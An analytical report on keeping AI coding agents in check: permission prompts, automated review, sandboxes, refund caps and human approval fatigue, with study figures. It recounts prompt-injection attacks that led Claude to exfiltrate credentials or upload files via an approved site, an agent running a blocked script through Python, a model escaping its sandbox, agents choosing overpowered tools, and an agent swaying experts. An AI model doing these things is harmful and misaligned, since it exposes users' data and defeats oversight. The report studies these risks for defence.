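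Yan's result is a warning about one way of giving people larger decisions, not about larger decisions in general. Eighteen prompts in a short session are also far fewer than a programmer may see in a day, so judging every action was easier in the study than it would be at work. Yan also recruited some of the later participants only for the group that set rules, so the groups weren't fully random. Still, choosing "ask" only postpones a decision. An employer that wants fewer and larger decisions may have to make some of them itself, for instance by forbidding agents to delete anything permanently, so that a tired employee can't approve it.

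## The case for limiting what agents can reach

Supporters of strict limits want to prevent every serious harm by denying agents the access they would need to cause it. If an agent can't permanently delete data, for example, a careless reviewer can't approve a permanent deletion. This argument holds whether people or models make better reviewers, because both let some dangerous actions through. Supporters therefore argue that an organisation should decide beforehand how much damage it can tolerate and withhold any access that would let an agent do more.

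Anthropic, which has made automated review its default, accepts much of this argument. *How we contain Claude across products*, which the company published in May 2026, divides the risk from an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better models and safeguards have reduced the chance, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Anthropic therefore advises developers to limit what an agent can reach before trying to steer its behaviour.

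### Willison's argument

When Anthropic announced the new default in August 2026, Willison accepted that auto mode improved on constant prompting. But he pointed out that it still missed some dangerous actions, and he wanted more independent evidence that it could stop prompt injection. In the meantime, he would look for "a productive way to run agents" without access to data or tools that could do harm. Keeping agents productive under such limits is difficult, since an agent with no access at all is safe but useless.

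Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with him that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. Rehberger also recommends restricting the agent's network access, monitoring it, and keeping passwords and keys where it can't read them. OpenAI has also written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to Fortune (2025).

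Which access to remove depends on the harm. For leaks, Willison looks for an agent that can read private data, reads material that strangers can write, and can send information out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak. An agent that summarises customers' emails can't pass them to an attacker if it can't contact anyone outside. It could still delete them, so deletion needs a separate limit.

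The best evidence for Willison's view comes from an exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Its setup steps included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explains that its model-based defences rely on what the user wants, and here the user had given the instruction. The company concluded that only limits on the network and on the files Claude could read would have stopped the attack.

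Auto mode didn't exist at the time, and its built-in rule against sending out secrets might well stop the same prompt today. But the rule can still fail because a model applies it, whereas an agent that can't open the file can't send its contents.

### Ways to limit an agent

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege in 1975. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agents at five levels. An organisation can restrict which tools the agent sees, whether the current step may use them, which files, recipients or amounts it may name, how much data it gets back, and what powers a subagent inherits. For example, an agent that answers questions about orders may need to know that a payment arrived, but not the customer's full card number.

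Limiting an agent's tools takes more work than giving it every tool and trusting it to choose the weakest one that works, but agents are bad at making that choice. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that they commonly pick a more powerful tool than they need, especially after a temporary failure. Prompt instructions had limited effect after such failures, but further training reduced the problem substantially. *FORTIS* (2026) found that agents favour tools that need fewer details filled in, and that they treat a request about several items as a reason to use a tool that reaches across all of them. Nobody was attacking the agents in that study, so ordinary convenience is enough to make them overreach.

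Credentials that expire soon are less useful to a thief, but it's better if the agent never holds them. Willison likes a method used by Deno Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code. Code inside the sandbox gets a placeholder instead of the real key, and software outside swaps in the key when the code contacts a site the key is meant for. The malicious package Willison imagined, which sends out all the data it can find, would find a worthless placeholder instead of the key.

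A separate test system lets an agent make mistakes on copies of the data. It doesn't protect the live system if the agent can reach that system from the test one, as the agent at PocketOS reportedly could.

Organisations can also make operations reversible. Anthropic's Cowork can let an agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. The agent could presumably still overwrite a file with rubbish, so the organisation also needs backups that the agent can't reach. Payments are often hard to recover, so spending limits can cap the loss.

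### A refund agent with a cap

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends giving an agent the same controls as a person in the same job. Its example is customer support, where staff must expect some customers to lie to them or threaten them. The business assumes that these customers will sometimes succeed, so it uses ordinary software to cap the refunds that a support worker or agent can give.

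Take the online shop from earlier sections, whose agent handles complaints from customers who have paid twice. Suppose the shop's payment software checks every refund against four rules:

- The money must go to the card that paid for the order. These cards are the approved recipients.
- One refund can't exceed $100.
- The agent can't refund the same payment twice.
- The agent's refunds can't exceed $1,000 in a day.

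The software applies these rules without consulting a model, so no email can talk it out of them.

| Error | What happens |
|---|---|
| The agent enters $6,000 instead of $60 | The software rejects it |
| Hidden instructions tell the agent to pay a stranger's account | The software rejects it |
| The agent starts refunding every order from the past month | It has to stop at $1,000 for the day |
| A customer lies about having paid twice | The customer gets up to $100 |
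| The agent misreads an order number and refunds someone else | The refund goes through |
| A customer did pay $60 twice, and the agent refunds both payments | Both refunds go through, and the order is free |
| The agent refuses a refund that it owes | The rules don't help |
| The agent's reply includes another customer's address | The rules don't help, because they cover only payments |

The agent can still make many mistakes under these rules, but they cap the losses from refunds. If customers discover a story that always gets a refund, the agent can pay out at most 16 refunds of $60 a day. If nobody checks the records over a weekend, the shop can lose at most about $2,000.

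The limit holds only if the agent can't change the rules or the records they rely on. An agent that could edit the card attached to an old order could add its own approved recipient, so the shop would have to prevent such edits too.

The cap can also block work the shop wants done. Suppose a billing fault charges 200 customers $60 twice. The shop owes them $12,000, but the agent must stop after 16 refunds, and the other 184 customers wait until someone raises the cap. The interruption is probably worthwhile here, since a person should confirm that the fault is real before the shop pays out $12,000. If it happened every week, though, the shop would be tempted to raise the cap permanently.

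### Written rules and enforced limits

Many teams write their limits as instructions to the agent. Claude Code, for example, reads a file called CLAUDE.md that can contain standing rules for a project. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 of these files from public projects to see how many of their security rules the product's built-in controls could enforce. A model identified 870 security rules and looked for a control matching each one. Two security practitioners then independently checked a sample of 180 passages.

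Only 4.4% of the rules had a match on the strictest standard, and about 16% did on looser ones. A team can enforce "never run npm publish" by blocking that command, which releases software to the public. Blocking can't enforce "run npm publish only when cutting a release", because the control has no information about when a release is due. The built-in controls can't enforce "never commit secrets" either, because they don't read the contents of files.

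These figures cover only what Claude Code offers without extra programming. Teams may have written their own checks, which Yan didn't count. Many of the projects were small and recent, and the search missed about a third of the security rules in the files.

The results count against trying to turn a written policy into fixed rules line by line. But limits could still prevent more than 4% of the harms people worry about, because Yan rejected any control that would also block many safe actions, and limits on access often do. For example, no built-in control expresses "never log customer data", but an agent that can't open customer records can't log them. The team also loses any legitimate work that needed those records.

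Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to compare a page of written rules with an enforced limit. Three coding agents, running with approval prompts off, faced four temptations:

- a forbidden route to a service that had refused the agent's request
- a powerful access token left lying in the project, next to a documented way to do something destructive
- a planted instruction to send a token elsewhere
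- a recommendation to install a package that the task didn't need

For the first three, a filter with no model in it could block the forbidden requests.

Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 runs behind the filter, and the filter stopped every attempt. Three of those 5 runs had no rules file and two had one. In 7 of the 45 runs without the filter, a forbidden request reached the service, which refused it in 3 of them. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, agents with written rules never faced these three temptations without the filter, so the experiment can't show whether the written rules would have been enough.

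There are hints that the written rules helped. Without them, one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, used the token it had found in all 5 runs. With them, it tried in only one run of 5, and the filter blocked it. But written rules can also make an agent's work worse. Codex passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it, because it applied one rule to parts of the tasks that Dhuri hadn't meant it to cover. The other agents' scores barely changed. The filter did not depend on how an agent interpreted the rules, but it worked only because Dhuri had listed every forbidden route beforehand.

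### Some limits leave a way round

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) switched built-in controls on and off in six coding agents. They ran the agents on the same model, GLM-5.2, and planted attacks in 23 otherwise legitimate tasks. In the table, attack success is the share of intended harmful effects that occurred, and task success is the share of checks the agents passed on the legitimate work.

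| Control | Attack success, off → on | Task success, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Restriction to certain folders | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |

Network isolation stopped nearly every attack, but it also stopped the agents from downloading things the tasks required. Lists of allowed commands interfered much less with the work but stopped only half of the attacks. In one run, the list blocked an agent from running a malicious script directly, so the agent ran it through Python, which was on the list.

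This supports Willison, who wrote in March that he doesn't trust lists of approved command patterns "at all". He would assume that a command can do anything its process has permission to do, and limit what the process can reach.

The effectiveness of boundaries also varies between products. Restricting Codex to certain folders cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero, but a similar restriction in Claude Code left it at 97.5%. Buyers should test what a product's "path restriction" feature restricts.

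The table can't be used to rank the controls, because Zhu and colleagues tested each one on its own set of two to four tasks. A list of forbidden commands works only against commands that someone has thought to forbid, even though it looks almost ideal in the table. The results might also differ with a stronger model, which could be better at refusing attacks or at finding ways round a control.

### What limits cost

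A common objection is that limits get in the way of useful work, and *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they do. It tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times each, under three policies. The first policy gave an agent full control of its machine, and the second gave it the powers of an ordinary user. The third and strictest also restricted network access to 205 listed sites, made most of the file system read-only, and blocked ways to gain more powers.

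Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its running costs rose by between 16% and 167%. The policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, and about three-quarters of that drop appeared as soon as the agents lost administrator rights.

The agents rarely gave up. More often, they ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from scratch because the usual download was blocked. An organisation that adopts strict limits should budget for that extra cost.

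A company could also find out in advance where the limits will cause problems by trying its own routine jobs under a proposed policy before giving them to an agent. On tasks whose standard solution still worked under the strictest policy, agents did almost as well as before. On the solvable tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

The study probably makes limits look more burdensome than they need to be, for two reasons. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one by running into it. The researchers also refused to add sites to the network list to suit the tasks, although most companies would add them. But someone then has to maintain the list, which is the upkeep Anthropic objects to. The study didn't measure how much the limits improved security.

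Limits can also save work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use, because the agent didn't need approval for actions inside the boundary. Anthropic also notes that an organisation can deploy a read-only database agent far more widely than one that can change live data.

If the limits are too tight, staff will look for ways around them. OpenAI's staff sometimes switched Codex to full access to avoid prompts, and people blocked from a useful site have a similar motive. An employer can lock the settings, but then someone in a hurry may run a different agent on a personal laptop, where the employer's limits don't apply. Keeping limits in place therefore requires quick decisions on requests for more access.

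### Harm through permitted access

A limit on what an agent can reach doesn't distinguish proper from improper uses of the access it allows. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork, which could send data only to approved sites. Those sites had to include Anthropic's own service because Cowork can't run without it. Instructions hidden in a file told Claude to upload the user's other files to that service, using an attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because its destination was on the approved list.

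Anthropic now says that approving a site grants access to everything someone can do there, and it lets Cowork contact Anthropic's service only with the session's own credentials. Anthropic had built the faulty filter itself, while the standard isolation tools underneath it held, so it advises other developers to be wary of custom components. Standard tools aren't a guarantee, however. Willison recounts that an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox during a cybersecurity test in July 2026.

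Isolation can also hide an agent from the people meant to monitor it. Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine where Cowork worked. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but concedes that reading them afterwards is not as good as live monitoring.

### Combining limits with automated review

An automated reviewer can help catch errors that limits don't prevent. In the shop, a reviewer with access to the payment record may catch the customer who lied about paying twice. If it doesn't, the cap limits the loss on that refund to $100.

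Anthropic recommended this combination in May, describing auto mode as a layer "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one". But auto mode is now on by default in Claude Code and the sandbox isn't, so many users presumably run auto mode without a sandbox.

The two approaches conflict when the reviewer can lift the limit. Codex's Auto-review can let an action leave the sandbox, and it approved nearly every request in OpenAI's snapshot, so containing those actions depended on the reviewer's judgement. In Cowork's original design, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine and no component could grant an exception. Anthropic argues that administrators should set such absolute boundaries for users who can't judge a command themselves.

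An organisation could let a reviewer approve exceptions to a limit when the organisation can tolerate or reverse the worst result. For example, the reviewer could allow a download from an unfamiliar site into a sandbox that holds no secrets. For everything else, only a person working outside the agent's session should be able to change the limit. The shop's reviewer could then decide whether a customer deserves $60, but neither it nor the agent could raise the $1,000 cap.

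## Do automated reviewers catch what people miss?

In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6% of them. The gap is far too large to be chance. But a company considering dropping approval prompts needs to know whether its own staff, doing their own work, are as careless as the people in the experiment. The result is much less informative about that.

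### The experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the dangerous command did no harm.

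Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 937 of them. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table follow from these counts.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
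| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added almost nothing to auto mode. If either the testers or auto mode could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, but nearly 15% of the ones it blocked. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed may have been harder for everyone, but a few commands that came up repeatedly could produce the same pattern, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used.

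It matters a great deal who makes the final decision. If auto mode passed everything it blocked to a person who answered as the testers did, the two together would stop only the 137 commands that both objected to, or 13%. People would presumably look harder at a command that a reviewer had just flagged, so the real figure should be higher. Still, this is a good reason for Anthropic's hard denials, which a user can't override with a click.

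Anthropic reports how each side handled the dangerous commands, but not how often either refused harmless ones. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. But auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in the company's March test, so the omission probably doesn't change which side did better.

### Tired, or never looking

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue can explain only part of this result, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Enforced breaks, one of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose, might at best have kept their catch rate at about 17%.

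Even the drop from 17% to 5% may not be due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts when the command appeared may have been clicking fastest from the start.

A more likely reason for the low starting rate is that the testers had nothing to lose. The project wasn't theirs, and they were being paid to get through a coding task. Someone who assumed the test environment was disposable could understand a command that deletes everything and still approve it. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful than usual. People working on their own systems would probably have caught more, but Anthropic has no figure for how many more.

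It's also unclear how well the testers could read commands. Anthropic's text describes them as professional testers, but the chart that Willison reproduced from the announcement labels them developers. A professional tester can be good at finding faults in an app without knowing what a shell command does.

The commands were clearly dangerous, which should have helped the people, but they still did badly. The obvious danger also helped auto mode. Its reviewer is weakest at judging whether the user has agreed to a risky action, and it hardly has to make that judgment when a command is flagrantly dangerous and has nothing to do with the task. The 89% is therefore a poor guide to ambiguous requests, which the next section covers.

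Finally, Anthropic sells the product and published the result in the post announcing the new default. The outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against a biased count, but the choice of commands could still be biased, and the post doesn't list them.

### People who are looking for danger

People do far better when they expect threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions in a browser game where players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them.

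Players missed about a third of the threats overall, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete every file on the machine. They caught about 88% of these, almost exactly auto mode's score in Anthropic's experiment. The match is a coincidence, since the commands were different and the players chose to play. But the players' score suggests that many people can recognise an obviously destructive command, and that Anthropic's testers mostly weren't looking or didn't mind.

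The players also blocked many safe commands, including a routine one for clearing out old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Blocking safe commands this often would be impractical in a job where nearly every command is harmless.

Players' success depended heavily on how visible the danger was. They missed 35% of commands that went beyond the task, for example by opening a file of cloud credentials. They missed "npm run analyze" most often, at 64.7%, even though the game displayed the script it would run in the history just above the prompt. The command sounds like a routine report, but it runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and here the script sent data to an outside site.

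People rarely notice attacks on an AI agent when nobody has told them to look for any. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in an applicant's CV led the agent to recommend that applicant for a job. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts did worse than others on some tasks. Li and colleagues think the experts paid attention to how the agent was working and trusted what it produced.

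The next table sets these results beside those of Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers judged requests of which half were unsafe.

| People in the study | Did they know to look for danger? | Dangers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, deceptive agents | No | 8.6% |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | No | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | Yes | 45.0% |
| scalex.dev, all threats | Yes | About two-thirds |
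| Hossain and colleagues, best prompt | Yes | 75.8% |
| scalex.dev, obviously destructive commands | Yes | About 88% |

The studies differ in too many ways for their exact order to mean much. Li and colleagues' participants, for instance, had to notice that an agent's work was wrong, which is different from refusing a command. But people who were looking for problems clearly caught more than people who weren't. The 13.6% reflects what people do when they have no particular reason to look, which is unfortunately the case for most permission prompts, so it shouldn't be read as the most that human review can catch.

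### How people approve at work

Records from real use might settle whether working programmers resemble the testers, but the approval rates that Anthropic reported for Claude Code, 93% in March and 97% in August, don't measure how many dangerous commands users approved. If a user gets 1,000 prompts, two of them for dangerous commands, and refuses 30, the approval rate is 97% whether or not those 30 include the dangerous two.

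The rise from 93% to 97% could have happened without habits getting worse. Newer models may have proposed fewer objectionable commands, and the group of people still answering prompts may have changed as others switched the prompts off.

OpenAI's approval figure has a similar problem. Trębacz and colleagues ran their automated reviewer on requests from March 2026 that OpenAI's staff had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% could be harmless requests that the reviewer wrongly blocked or dangerous ones that staff had missed. Because the sample contained only approved requests, it couldn't show whether the reviewer would have missed dangers that staff had caught.

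In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about seven types of action. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one type without looking closely. They were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% said they often approve without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services.

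Developers who check an agent's code carefully aren't much more careful with its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without checking it, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could easily be chance. A manager therefore can't infer from thorough code reviews that the same developers read their permission prompts.

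Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, so something else about these developers probably explains the gap. But the result gives little reason to expect that a security briefing would fix approval habits.

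The survey is self-reported and its sample wasn't meant to be representative, but it suggests that some developers review actions more carefully than others. Roughly a third said they don't often approve any type of action without careful review, and even for internet access, nearly two-thirds didn't report doing so often. Anthropic's experiment averages over people like these and people who approve everything without careful review.

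### Harm in real sessions

Only two of the tests behind Anthropic's claim that auto mode matches or beats manual review compared it with people. One was the experiment, and the other used records of real use. The prompt injection tests, for example, instead compared auto mode with agents that had no such guardrail and with OpenAI's reviewer.

Anthropic analysed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm means a severity score of 7 or higher, the level of deleting rows from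 a live database. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

This is the only evidence comparing the three positions' safety that comes from harm in actual work, and it agrees with the experiment's results. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode or why. The invented numbers below reproduce its percentages exactly.

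| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

In this example, auto mode looks more than twice as safe but does slightly more harm. This could happen if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily, perhaps because those sessions run longer and give the systems more to flag. There is no sign that this happened, but a count of harmful actions per 1,000 sessions, or per hour of agent work, would rule it out. Anthropic presumably has the data.

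Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Those who chose it may have been more experienced or doing safer work. Some users may have followed Anthropic's advice to handle live systems by hand, which would have put the riskiest sessions under manual approval.

"Manual approval" may not mean that a person reviewed the command. Nearly half of active command-line users had a rule that automatically allowed almost any shell command. If Anthropic counted their sessions as manual, some of the harm came from commands that nobody had been asked about. Auto mode suspends those rules, so part of its advantage could come from that, however well it judges commands. Those users would still benefit, but a company could get the same benefit by deleting the rules.

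A model used as the grader may accept weak evidence of consent as readily as the automated reviewer does. If so, it will record some unrequested actions as requested and leave them out of the count. These errors would be concentrated in auto mode sessions, because the actions that get past the reviewer are the ones that look authorised to a model. Having people grade a sample without knowing which mode each session used would show whether this matters.

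### Reviewing finished code

People who want fewer permission prompts often say that humans should judge the finished work instead, which is reassuring only if reviewers keep their standards up. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers of agent-written code on public GitHub projects over about seven months of 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten proposed changes, and together they had written 11,429 reviews. The study ordered the reviews by each person's experience and divided them into tenths.

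| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Overall approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the two halves, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

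Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually sound. They may have been overloaded, since the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Or they may have begun approving out of habit. The researchers favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to show the largest drop in comments.

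If the same people approve more of the agents' code and comment on it less, that isn't very strong evidence that they are reviewing less carefully. They would do the same if the code got better, because they would find fewer problems to write about.

Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents weren't submitting smaller changes either. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against the idea that the code simply improved over the year. But experience also grows over the year, so the two are hard to separate. All the main agents also received updates during the period, and the study didn't measure the quality of their code.

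The evidence doesn't cover what happened to the code afterwards. If experienced reviewers let through more changes that later proved faulty, they had become careless, but if the fault rate stayed the same, they had learned whom to trust and saved everyone some time.

Even the most experienced reviewers in this study approved fewer than half of the changes outright, although most of their other reviews were comments, not refusals. That is still far below the 97% of permission prompts that people approve. People seem to think more carefully when reviewing finished code than when approving commands, but employers can't count on this continuing.

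### When more prompts make people miss more

If attention runs out, a cautious employer who asks for more approvals could end up with worse oversight. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simple model of a tiring reviewer. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests the person has reviewed so far and C is the number they can handle before they tire. After that, reliability falls by s with each further request until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan sets s at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is therefore perfect for the first 25 requests, 60% reliable at the 45th, and 20% reliable from the 65th on.

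Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a day, 5 of them dangerous and scattered at random. If a person reviews all 100, their average reliability is about 56%, so they catch 2.8 of the 5 on average. Now suppose a guardrail sends only the 30 riskiest-looking requests to the person and allows the other 70, including one dangerous request. With fewer requests to review, the person stays alert enough to catch nearly all of the other four. The organisation therefore stops more dangerous requests than it would if the person reviewed all 100.

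Turan ran the same comparison on 125 actions that he had labelled by hand, with a model scoring how risky each one was.

| Capacity (C) | Best share to send to a person | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if the person saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the model, when the guardrail sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guardrail sent 26%, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100.

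Turan says that all these results come from a simulation, with no human reviewers. The conclusion that too many prompts can do harm follows largely from the assumption that people tire in this way. Turan judged that about two-thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking, which is very unlike ordinary work, so the percentages in the table aren't forecasts. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, although a real one could recover by taking a break.

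The most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches every danger. At their best, Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangers. If a company's staff perform similarly, they will still miss most dangers after the company cuts the number of prompts, so it will also have to change what the prompts show or who answers them.

The model also doesn't justify removing people altogether. In each of Turan's three cases, the best policy sent the person well over half of the actions. That share would be much lower at work, where few actions are dangerous, but the guardrail should still save the person's attention for the requests most likely to need it.

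### Careful and expert reviewers

None of these studies compares auto mode with a specialist who is responsible for a system and checks each change to it. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's March test, which included 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. Auto mode missed about nine of them (17%).

Some of those nine may well be dangers that an employee caught and auto mode would have allowed, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. The set can't show which of the two is better overall, because it leaves out actions that nobody noticed. But it contains the kind of case missing from the August experiment, where someone who knew the work objected to an action that looked reasonable.

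In March, Anthropic warned that auto mode may be worse for people who carefully approve every action. The August experiment didn't test such people, so it gives no reason to revise that warning. Auto mode may have since improved enough to outperform them, but Anthropic would need a different experiment to show it.

Experts can also be swayed by an AI agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a policy with an agent's help. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

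Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and an analyst might resist a bad argument more firmly than a debatable one. But an expert who reads an agent's case for an action before judging the action may just repeat the agent's opinion. Anthropic removes the agent's prose before its automated reviewer sees a request for this reason. Employers could also withhold the agent's prose from human experts, at least until the experts have formed their own opinions.

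The evidence supports replacing prompts with automated review where people approve by habit and the dangers are obvious. It justifies making auto mode the default for a programmer who would otherwise click through dozens of prompts a day. It doesn't justify removing a database specialist's approval of changes to a live database. To test that, someone would have to give specialists a realistic copy of a system they know, hide a few dangerous changes among many routine ones, and count both the dangerous changes missed and the safe ones blocked. Some of the dangerous changes should be recognisable only to a person who knows the system, such as deleting a table that looks unused but that the payroll software reads once a month.

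## Why tests of automated reviewers disagree

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of the dangerous actions in a small set taken from real use. A month later, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) put its miss rate at 81%. Both figures are probably accurate, but the tests used very different cases and counted different things as misses, so neither figure is auto mode's general miss rate.

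The table gives the main published results. AmPermBench is Ji and colleagues' test, and Qwen Code is a coding agent from the developers of the Qwen models. OpenAI reports that its reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, which makes its miss rate 9.7%.

| Date in 2026 | Product | Cases | Who ran the test | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary ones | Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
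| March | Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 5.7% | Not tested |
| April | Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | OpenAI (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests staff had approved |
| April | Claude Code | AmPermBench | Ji and colleagues | 81% | 31.9% of permitted actions it reviewed |
| November | Claude Code | AmPermBench tasks | Yang and colleagues | 54% | 37% |
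| November | Codex | AmPermBench tasks | Yang and colleagues | 93% | 10% |
| November | Qwen Code | AmPermBench tasks | Yang and colleagues | 80% | 31% |

The companies got far lower miss rates than the outside researchers. Most of the gap seems to come from the choice of cases rather than from bias.

### What each test counted

Anthropic's 52 cases include only actions that somebody noticed, and a reviewer may miss a larger share of those that go unnoticed. The set is also small, so nine misses out of 52 are consistent with a true miss rate for such cases of anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

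OpenAI wrote synthetic cases of unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations because its own records contained too few dangerous actions. It built Auto-review to stop these kinds of harm, and the reviewer is lenient about smaller damage. In a separate set of prompt injection cases, Auto-review caught 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code or send data out. When Trębacz and colleagues also counted deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say Auto-review allowed most of the extra cases because the damage wasn't serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

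AmPermBench, by contrast, counts any change to the wrong object, however small. If an agent deletes a colleague's forgotten test file and the reviewer allows it, AmPermBench records a miss where OpenAI might record a correct approval.

AmPermBench contains 128 requests for routine operations work: cancelling jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up branches and old files. The purpose of each request is clear, but many don't specify which objects the agent may touch or how far it may go. Claude Code's agent made 253 changes in response. Of these, 93 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. The reviewer judged the other 160 and missed 70.3% of those that were out of scope.

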